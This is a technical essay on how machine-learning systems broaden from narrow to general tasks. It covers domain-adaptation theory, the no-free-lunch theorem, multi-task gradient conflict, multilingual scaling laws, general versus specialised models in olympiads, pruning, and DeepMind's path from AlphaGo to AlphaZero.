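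The same paper also calculates when old data stop being useful. With settings chosen to resemble the reviews, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain. Beyond that, under this analysis, it is better to ignore the old domain entirely, even if it could supply unlimited data. Examples from the old domain are biased, so they can reduce the error only to a certain level. Once the new domain's own examples do better than that, adding the old ones makes the error worse.

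The joint error matters most for telling whether a new domain differs in degree or in kind, and it is also the hardest term to estimate. Estimating it takes labelled examples from the new domain, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt an old classifier. For the reviews, they reasonably assumed it was negligible, because a word like "excellent" is praise whether the review is of a novel or a frying pan. So the theory defines precisely what would make a domain different in kind, but a team usually has to try the new domain to find out whether it is.

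### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives a much more pessimistic result. It shows that if every possible assignment of right answers is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average error on cases outside the training data. People sometimes cite this result as proof that every domain needs its own method.

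For example, suppose three receipts remain unseen and each is either claimable or not. There are eight possible sets of right answers, all still equally likely after the program has seen the training data. Whatever the program guesses, it gets all three right under one set, two right under three sets, one right under three sets and none right under one set. Its average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as for random guessing, so the training data make no difference.

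To choose between algorithms, researchers normally hold back some data and pick the algorithm that does best on it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a scientist who instead picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods perform equally well.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use such theorems to argue that there is no such thing as a general-purpose algorithm. The argument needs the assumption that all problems are equally likely, and a world like that would contain almost no patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make this exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. For a random string of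 n bits,

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1 − k)

so the chance that some program at least 21 bits shorter than the string can produce it is about one in a million at most. Real datasets compress far more than that. The researchers also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into the form of images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure at all, yet the networks still learned patterns that held on new cases. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that neural networks have a general preference for simple patterns and that very different domains reward it.

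Wolpert argues that an algorithm does well only if it suits the problems it actually meets, and that showing these problems aren't uniformly distributed doesn't by itself show which algorithm suits them. He doesn't claim that they are uniformly distributed. He objects that earlier attempts to refute the theorem with complexity theory just assumed a preference for simple problems. The experiments with the tables are better evidence than an assumption, but people tend to collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern, so the sample is biased towards problems that have one.

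We can therefore infer little from the theorem about whether a system for one city's streets will need a new method for the next city, because both cities belong to the same highly patterned world. (Lighthill's argument about combinatorial explosion was limited in a similar way, since it applied only to programs that treated every combination as worth checking.) The theorem does show that a method that works across many domains must rely on something those domains share.

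### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Multi-task theory starts by assuming that the tasks do share something, and works out how much that saves. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, considers a program that faces many related tasks, such as recognising each letter of the alphabet. Straightening a tilted character helps with every letter, so the program can learn it once. For neural networks that learn a common set of features, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

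a + b / n

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how complicated the possible features are. With invented values of a = 50 and b = 10,000, and ignoring constants, a single task needs 10,050 examples. Ten tasks need 1,050 each, a hundred need 150 each and a thousand need 60 each. The cost of learning the features becomes very small when enough tasks share it, but the 50 never goes away.

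Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, reach a similar result with more refined mathematics. They write each predictor as f(h(x)), where h turns the input x into a short list of features and is the same for every task, and f uses those features for one task. Their error bound includes a part from learning h, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and a part from learning f, which shrinks only with more examples of that task.

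Their result for tasks the program has not yet encountered is more relevant to widening. In that result, the part of the bound that comes from learning h typically falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of training tasks, regardless of how many examples each task has. Halving that part takes four times as many tasks, and more examples of the existing tasks can't replace them. On this analysis, developers who want a system to handle new tasks should prioritize variety in the training tasks.

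The variety of tasks needed can be very large. In one worked case, Maurer and colleagues show that learning tasks together beats learning them separately if the number of tasks is much larger than K²d, where K is the number of shared features and d is the number of input dimensions. With 10 features and 1,000 dimensions, that means far more than 100,000 tasks. This condition comes from a bound, so many fewer tasks may be enough. Sharing features has little benefit when the inputs have about as few dimensions as there are shared features, because the features then barely simplify the inputs.

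All of this holds only if a single set of features serves most of the tasks and any new task comes from the same source (Baxter calls it an "environment") as the training tasks. He cites an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others. The new characters clearly came from the same environment as the old ones. The theorems don't cover a program that moves from Japanese characters to a task from a different environment, such as processing expense claims.

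If the first condition fails, and no shared features suit all the tasks, the bounds still hold but are useless. They limit only how far the program falls short of the best that any shared features could achieve, and that best is itself poor. Maurer and colleagues call it a "fundamental hope" of their approach that the best is good enough. The error of the best shared features plays the same role as the joint error in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Engineers have found that training one network on incompatible tasks can cause considerable interference between them.

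### Can a better algorithm close the gap?

For about a decade, researchers on domain generalisation tried to design algorithms that would do well in a domain for which they had no data. They trained a program on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same kinds of object, and it had to find what stayed the same across them. They then tested it on a domain they had held back, such as sketches.

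Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, checked how well this had worked by comparing eight of the specialised algorithms with ordinary training, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error. They gave every method the same networks and amount of tuning, used seven image collections, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings with data from the training domains, ordinary training got 67.0% of the held-back images right on average, while the best specialised algorithm got 67.2% and the worst 65.5%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any of their three ways of choosing settings.

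Ordinary training also beat the previously published results on the four collections for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave a comparison. They attributed this to a bigger network, careful tuning and augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or recoloured ones. So techniques for improving a system within its domain also helped outside it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim that a better algorithm was impossible, but they asked why anyone should expect a network that has seen only photographs to recognise cartoons, when the easy solution is to collect some cartoons.

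OpenAI did roughly that with CLIP, a model released in 2021 and trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. CLIP did far better than earlier models on sketches, paintings and other styles that had been hard for networks trained on photographs, and many researchers took this as a sign that it could generalise to new domains.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, suspected a simpler explanation, that CLIP had seen many sketches and paintings in its training data because the web is full of them. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but it had left in other pictures in the same styles. The new study sorted about 200 million web images by style. At least 7.9% of them, some 16 million, were drawings, paintings or similar renditions, compared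 with at least 0.4% in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs used to train earlier models. When the researchers trained CLIP on 57 million natural images alone, it did markedly worse on renditions, and they call the apparent generalisation of web-trained models an illusion.

Two further studies had similar results. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides test images by how well the pretrained model already matched them with the right words. The leading methods scored close to the best achievable on well-matched images but did poorly on the rest. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains in the standard tests are not well separated, and that the tests are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data already cover them.

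"Illusion" fairly describes the evidence but not the product, since a company that wants software to recognise sketches now has it. In terms of the bound, pretraining on the web widened the old domain until it included the new one, which closed the gap. In Chollet's terms, the developers "bought" the skill with data. This is the strongest argument for treating widening as a matter of degree, and it holds wherever the web or another source of data already covers the wider domain. High scores on sketches are weak evidence of how a system will perform in domains the data doesn't cover.

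### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

Protein structure prediction is a good test of both effects because researchers can compare a prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms. DeepMind built the model's final stage around features that all proteins share. That stage gives each amino acid a rigid piece of backbone with a position and an orientation, then predicts the angles of its side chain.

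Extending AlphaFold 2 from single protein chains to several chains bound together took fairly modest changes. AlphaFold-Multimer, also from 2021, used most of the same design but was trained on such complexes. Drugs, DNA and metal ions were harder to add. A drug molecule has no protein backbone, and drugs aren't all built from the same 20 parts as proteins are, so AlphaFold 2 had no way to describe one, even if it had been trained on a hundred times as many protein structures.

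Abramson, Adler and colleagues describe the redesign in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, published in 2024. AlphaFold 3 still treats a standard amino acid, or a building block of DNA or RNA, as one unit, but it breaks everything else down into single atoms. It replaces the backbone pieces and angles with a diffusion model, which starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible structure. The training objective also changed, so the network now learns to put atoms back after the developers have scattered them. The team still used the public database of measured structures as its main source of data, and kept the basic idea of a large network that models how each pair of units is related.

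This was a change of kind by the definition used here, although the test of success stayed much the same. Unlike the older AlphaFold-Multimer, the new diffusion model tended to produce neat, made-up structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. To discourage this, the developers added AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the training data, because they showed such stretches as long loose ribbons.

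AlphaFold 3 could accept almost any small molecule, but it was not equally good at all of them. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on 2,600 structures of proteins with ligands, all released after the systems' training data ended. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, as most drugs do. Accuracy fell as the targets became less like the training data, and the researchers concluded that the systems had largely memorised how ligands sit in their proteins.

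Another experiment from 2025, by Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, makes it less likely that such a fall is entirely due to unfamiliar targets being harder. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, and altered the amino acids in the pocket so that ATP should no longer fit or bind there. The systems often placed ATP in the pocket anyway. They seem to have learned which molecules go with which pockets better than they learned what makes a molecule bind.

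The redesign let AlphaFold 3 work on the wider domain, but its performance there still depends heavily on which parts of that domain its training data cover. More structures of unfamiliar proteins with ligands might fix much of this. Each structure takes laboratory work, though, and there is no source like the web to collect them from.

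## When does training on many tasks help a given task, and when does it hurt?

When examples of a task are scarce, as they are for drugs bound to unfamiliar proteins, developers can also train on other tasks in the hope of improving performance on the first. But the multi-task bounds don't guarantee that training will find the features the tasks share, and we can infer little from them about what happens when two tasks require different values for the same parameters.

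### A task that networks learn only alongside its parts

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduces an artificial task to test whether a network sometimes needs broad training to learn something narrow. The task uses parity, which is whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s.

The network receives a string of bits. The first few act as switches, and each switch has its own fixed set of positions in the rest of the string. If one switch is on, the right answer is the parity of the bits at its positions. If several are on, the answer is the parity of the bits at all their positions together. The network has to learn from examples which positions go with which switch.

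A small version has two switches, A and B, and the six bits 1 0 1 1 0 1. Switch A has positions 1 and 4, and switch B has positions 2 and 6.

| Switches on | Positions that count | Bits there | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 2 | Even |
| B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 | Odd |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | Odd |

Because an even number plus an odd number is odd, the third answer follows from the first two, and a network that can compute those two has very little left to learn.

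The experiment used four switches, each with four positions out of 64, so the combined task depended on 16 bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four component tasks and the combined task, and 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone had learned it after 2 billion examples.

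Parity is hard to learn because a partial solution does no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions is still wrong half the time, since the last bit reverses the answer half the time, so its errors don't show that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Networks don't try the choices one by one, but parities do become much harder to learn as more bits count. With the component tasks in the mixture, a network can learn four small parities first and then combine their answers. Nobody put the tasks in order, but the networks learned the component tasks first because they were easier, so those tasks served as a curriculum.

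Michaud and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of hidden layers, the layers between a network's input and output. The networks above had two, so the first could compute the parts and the second could combine them. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combined task, and they took much longer. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help, as only 16 of 40 succeeded. But single-layer networks also learned faster from the mixture than networks did from the combined task alone. Since single-layer networks have no later layer in which to combine the parts, some of the benefit of broad training must come from something else.

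The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and don't claim that real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that people train good narrow models on narrow data in many domains, and that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a huge collection of text. But their experiment shows that more of the same data can be a poor way to learn a narrow task, even when that task is the only goal.

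Breadth alone doesn't produce this benefit. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied parity tasks in which only one switch is ever on, so that no task is part of another. They described the learning of each skill k with the equation

R_k(T) / S = 1 / (1 + (S / R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2η · (d_k / D) · S · T))

where R_k(T) measures how well the model has learned the skill after training time T, S is full mastery, η is the learning rate and d_k / D is the share of the training examples that belong to the skill. Other skills matter only through that share. Adding unrelated tasks makes examples of skill k rarer, so the model takes longer to learn it.

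Nam and colleagues built this independence into their equations rather than discovering it. But after they fitted one extra constant to a network trained on a single skill, the equations predicted when an ordinary small network would learn each of five skills. For these parity tasks, then, whether extra tasks help depends on whether they are parts of the target task.

### Conflicting gradients

Unrelated tasks can slow each other down or, worse, interfere with each other. If they share parameters, an adjustment that reduces errors on one task may increase errors on another.

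Suppose a single network with just two parameters learns to read both the total and the date off a receipt. At some point in training, the change that would reduce errors on totals fastest is (4, 0), which raises the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged. For dates, it is (−1, 1). (Each change is that task's gradient with the signs reversed, which doesn't affect the calculation.) Ordinary training adds the two changes and takes a step in the direction (3, 1).

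We can estimate how a small step affects a task by multiplying each number in the step by the matching number in the task's own preferred change, then adding the results. For totals this gives 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12, so the network gets better at totals. For dates it gives 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, so the network gets worse at dates.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if they point more than 90 degrees apart. The same multiplication tests for this, and here it gives 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, where any negative number means conflict. Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

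g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) · g_B

For totals, this turns (4, 0) into (4, 0) − (−4/2) × (−1, 1) = (2, 2). For dates, it turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1). The new step is the sum, (2, 3).

| Method | Step | Effect on totals | Effect on dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 |

Both tasks now improve, though their total error falls less than before. Conflicting gradients aren't always harmful, because following their ordinary sum still reduces the total error. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when two other conditions also hold. One task's gradient must be much larger than the other's, so that it dominates the sum, and the error must curve sharply, so that a step of normal size helps the dominant task less and hurts the other more than you would expect from the gradients.

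"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. With PCGrad, one network learned all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% of those in a set of fifty. Ordinary joint training failed on at least half of each set. Separate networks for each task eventually did about as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the ten tasks and 15 million more on the fifty.

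### Do networks need gradient surgery?

Two studies from 2022 suggested that ordinary training, which just adds up the errors from all the tasks, had been underrated. One of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), compared it with PCGrad and several other special methods. Ordinary training was given the standard protections against overfitting and, for the robot tasks, rewards on a steadier scale. None of the special methods consistently beat it on images or on the Meta-World robot tasks. PCGrad also has to compute a separate gradient for every task, which made it about 35 times slower than ordinary training on a set of 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces.

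Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, a pair they chose because they expected a lot of interference. By varying the weight given to French, they traced a curve showing the best Chinese translation quality they could get at each level of French quality. PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods only reached points on that curve. Making the network deeper improved both languages at once. The deepest network had four times as many layers as the small one, yet it trained slightly faster than the small one did with one of the multi-task methods.

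The evidence is less settled for robot tasks. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that PCGrad was among the two best methods they tested on ten tasks, and still better than most of them on fifty. They also found that researchers had been comparing scores from two versions of the benchmark with very different rewards. When a robot successfully picked up an object and placed it, the reward reached around 1,200 in the old version and 10 in the new one. Every multi-task method did better with the new rewards, which are on a similar scale for all tasks, and PCGrad's advantage on the fifty tasks shrank. Some of the apparent conflict between tasks was probably due to badly scaled rewards.

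A larger network helps here too. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025), the same group enlarged a simple network until it had as many parameters as several designs made specifically for multi-task learning, and it matched or beat them. Large networks trained on only a few tasks showed signs of losing their ability to keep learning, while equally large networks trained on more tasks kept it.

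More varied tasks may still need a change of design. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained a single agent on video games, text adventures and the control of simulated bodies, and found that conflicting gradients limited its performance. The most effective remedy they tried was a mixture of experts, a network that sends different inputs to different sub-networks, so that fewer tasks update the same parameters. They report that the single agent then performed about as well as agents trained for one task each.

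Researchers still disagree about how much a count of gradient conflicts proves. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues that writing radiology reports and satisfying clinical constraints inherently conflict, and cites a "negative ratio" of 53.8% between their gradients. But two directions picked at random would conflict about half the time, so the ratio is weak evidence unless the conflicts are also large. Conflicts can also be simple to avoid. In *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025), training switched at random between two tasks, and the measured conflict fell towards zero without gradient surgery.

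In most of these tests, better tuning or a larger network helped at least as much as a new way of combining gradients. Tasks this similar do interfere with each other, but the interference seems to change the research problem mostly in degree rather than in kind.

### How much larger must a model be to add languages?

Languages provide the best measurements of how breadth hurts performance, because researchers can add them one at a time and score them all in the same way. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained models of a fixed size on text in between 7 and 100 languages. Adding languages improved performance up to about 15, especially on languages with little text of their own. Beyond that, performance fell, and average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages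 to 67.7% with 100. They called this pattern the "curse of multilinguality". Larger models lost less, which suggested that the decline came from the languages having to share limited capacity.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, turned this into a formula, drawing on 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The error in predicting text in a given language is

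L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text in that language. L∞ is the error that no amount of scale removes, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. They found φ = 0.11, and because it is positive, more languages need a larger model. They found ψ = −0.04, and because it is negative, each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model learns others too. So the formula contains both interference and positive transfer.

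It also finds that, to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, developers need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, and it takes about 3.8 times the compute. If the same exponents held for sixteen times as many languages, developers would need a model about twice as large, 7.5 times the text and nearly 15 times the compute. This is about as clear a difference of degree as the research on widening offers, since developers can calculate these requirements in advance.

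The calculation assumes that every language supplies the same amount of text and that none runs out, but in practice many do. In the researchers' own training runs for Hindi and Swahili, returns diminished as the models trained repeatedly on the same text. The formula also predicts a model's errors on text, which may not closely track its performance on a particular task.

Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hurts each of the others when a model learns them in pairs. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. Languages that share a writing system interfered with each other less on average. Pairs with the same script scored −0.23 and pairs with different scripts scored −0.39, on a scale where negative numbers mean interference. The researchers suggest that a shared script lets the model reuse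 fragments of words. A language that helped another often got no help in return.

Models may be able to hold many more languages than they do. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of the internal space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. But the study also measured a loss of quality in practice, and its size depended on data, compute and the method of evaluation. Two hidden layers are likewise enough for the parity networks to compute the combined task, but the networks didn't learn it when trained on that task alone.

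*English is Not All You Need* (2026) found little sign of the curse in the later stages of training. It reports on training pretrained models further in varying numbers of languages, either to solve mathematical problems or to write correct requests to other software. Adding languages generally improved results or left them unchanged, and languages with little text gained most. The only clear loss was in a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whose software requests got slightly worse after the first four or five languages. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains.

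### GPT-2 and GPT-3 started broad

Developers who add languages or robot tasks to a system are still extending a list they drew up themselves. Most language work around 2018 also proceeded task by task, with even less shared between tasks. Developers collected labelled examples for one task, such as answering questions about a passage, and trained a model for it. Even when they started from the same pretrained model for several tasks, they usually fine-tuned a separate copy for each.

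Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described existing systems as narrow experts and proposed an alternative in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, only to predict the next piece of text on about 8 million web pages. They reasoned that the web already contains demonstrations of many tasks, such as French phrases with their English translations and questions followed by their answers. A model that gets good enough at predicting such pages has to learn something about translating and answering, even though nobody has listed those tasks or labelled any examples.

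GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight tests of text prediction without training on any of them. It was much worse at specific jobs. Its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations into French were also poor, which is less surprising because its developers had filtered non-English pages out of the training data.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with much the same design and over a hundred times as many parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues tested it by putting a description of the task and a few worked examples in its input, without changing any parameters. It answered 71.2% of the questions in a large trivia test, more than the best fine-tuned systems in their comparison. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. It did no better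 than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

GPT-2's developers replaced the list of tasks with a single objective that covered all of them badly, rather than widening a narrow system such as a translation program. They then improved the results by scaling up. Changing the objective was a change in kind, while scaling was mostly a change in degree. Sutton described the same sequence in other fields. But in the later stages of training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, developers must again choose which tasks to include.

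### General models against specialised ones

Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain were general ones. Results from competitive programming support this claim. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. One, o1-ioi, had extra training on programming and used a procedure designed by engineers to generate thousands of candidate programs for each problem and choose among them. It scored 213 points in the live contest. The general model o3, tested afterwards with the same limit on submissions but no such procedure, scored about 396, enough for a gold medal. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a solution by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the answers. But o3 was also a newer model with more reinforcement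 learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality.

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, people translated the problems into formal language by hand, and Google DeepMind gave them to two specialised systems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof handled the rest by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

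A year later, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Gemini's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's. The contest sets new problems every year, so the two years' scores aren't strictly comparable.

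"General" also needs some qualification here. Google had given its model extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions and some hints about approaching Olympiad problems. And AlphaProof was not purely narrow, since it combined a pretrained language model with the learning method behind DeepMind's Go and chess programs. The specialised approach had not run out either. Two systems that write proofs in Lean, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle, also solved five of the six problems from 2025, although Seed-Prover finished its fifth after the contest was over. So general models caught up with specialised ones on the score and did away with the translation and the extra days. The specialised systems kept the advantage that a program can check their proofs. With a proof in English, somebody has to read it. (Whether training on mathematics makes a model better at anything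 else is a separate question.)

A specialist model can also outperform a general one when its own domain has enough data. Longpre and colleagues compared two ways of building a 2-billion-parameter model for a single language: fine-tuning a model that had already learned many languages, and training one from scratch on that language alone. The fine-tuned model was better at first, but the one trained from scratch became better after 144 to 283 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), depending on the language. The researchers offer no firm explanation. The pattern resembles a result from Ben-David and colleagues, who calculated for product reviews how much data from the target domain is enough that data from another domain stop being useful. English has enough text to pass such a threshold, but a developer working in a language with little text has good reason to start from the multilingual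 model.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a broad one

If broad training is sometimes necessary, a developer who wants only a narrow skill could train a general model first and then remove its other skills. The result might be cheaper to run, and safer if it lacked dangerous abilities. Michaud and colleagues tested this by pruning (deleting parts of a trained network).

The researchers took parity networks that had learned two separate combined tasks and tried to delete one task while keeping the other. The networks often used the same units for both. Even after the researchers deleted as much of a network as they could while keeping the wanted task, a little further training could often bring back some of the unwanted one. How entangled the tasks were varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point. When the researchers first trained on the wanted task with a penalty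 that pushed the weights of whole units towards zero, they could delete more of the network, and the unwanted task did not come back.

Pruning also did well on images of handwritten digits. The researchers began with a network that recognised all ten digits and wanted a small one that recognised only the even ones with 97% accuracy. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Pruning needed fewer examples for a given size, and only pruning could reliably get below 25 hidden units.

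For a more realistic test, they took Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and tried to turn it into a smaller model for Python code. Pruning the model by deleting units made it much worse, but some further training on Python repaired most of the damage. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning followed by retraining beat both training from scratch and distillation. The comparison leaves out the training of Llama itself, so it favours pruning only for someone who already has a general model. The researchers describe the result as tentative, and they didn't check whether the pruned model had lost its other abilities.

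They also tried deleting units at random instead of deleting those that seemed to matter least for Python. After enough further training, the two versions performed about equally well, so the method had evidently not found a group of "Python units" that a developer could keep while deleting the rest.

Michaud and colleagues connect this to an open question about what general ability consists of. A general model may be a large collection of separate skills, in which case developers should in principle be able to extract a competent specialist, even if the skills are spread across the network and hard to separate. But if its abilities all depend on one common algorithm, a specialist of the same strength may need most of the general model.

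## What had to change between one board game and many games?

Games are a good way to study how AI systems broaden, because every game has an agreed way to score it and one company, DeepMind, published most of the steps. Between 2016 and 2019, its researchers turned a program that played only Go into an algorithm that could learn Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 video games. Later projects tried to train a single network to play many games, and then to build agents that could play games they had not encountered in training.

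Other researchers had started with programs meant to play many games. In the General Game Playing competition, launched by Stanford University in 2005, the organisers gave each program the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and a short time to study them before play began. The entrants could play any game the language could describe, but none could compete with a dedicated chess program, which owed its strength to knowledge of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits DeepMind's AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong.

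### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Deep Blue's engineers could write a formula for judging a chess position, but nobody had found a good one for Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that used neural networks instead. Its policy networks suggested promising moves, and its value network estimated who would win from a given position. Monte Carlo tree search combined them by building a tree of possible continuations and spending most of its time on moves that a policy network rated highly or that had turned out well so far.

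AlphaGo relied heavily on people's knowledge of Go. Its policy network first learned to predict human moves in about 30 million positions from an online server, then improved by playing against itself. Its developers also gave it hand-made features, such as whether a "ladder", a common chasing sequence, would capture stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

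AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), dropped the human games and almost all the hand-made features. Its only inputs were the current positions of the stones, their positions over the last few turns, and whose turn it was. A single network now suggested moves and estimated the result, and the system started by playing at random.

The search took over the teaching role of the human games. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%. The program then tries out continuations and finds that B usually leads to better positions, so it ends up exploring B three times as often as A. The search has in effect revised the probabilities to 25% and 75%, and training pushes the network towards those numbers. The next search starts from better suggestions and can improve on them again. Training minimises

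l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the final result of the game, v is the network's forecast of it, π is the search's move probabilities and p is the network's own. The last term discourages large parameters θ, and c sets how strongly.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. Dropping the human games also removed an obstacle to widening, since developers no longer needed a large collection of expert games to start on a new game.

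### AlphaZero and the assumptions that held only for Go

AlphaGo Zero still contained assumptions that are false in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists the changes that turned it into AlphaZero.

One assumption was that every game ends in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo Zero maximised its probability of winning. But chess games can also end in draws. Suppose one move wins 10% of the time and otherwise draws, while another wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses. A program that maximises its probability of winning picks the second move. AlphaZero instead maximises its expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The first move is then worth 0.1 and the second −0.2, so AlphaZero picks the first.

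AlphaGo Zero also relied on symmetry. A Go position means the same after a rotation or reflection, so each position could be turned into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forwards and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero did not use it, even for Go. The developers also stopped tuning the search for each game, except to scale the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves in that game.

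| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input grids describing the position | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves the network can output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Games of self-play | 21 million | 44 million | 24 million |
| Training time | 34 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | Stockfish | Elmo |
| Wins, draws, losses in 100 games | 60, 0, 40 | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 |

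Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs for chess and shogi. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000, because its network had learned which continuations were worth examining. Critics objected that the chess match put Stockfish at a disadvantage, for instance by fixing the time at one minute a move. DeepMind played a longer match under more usual conditions for the version of the paper it published in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six.

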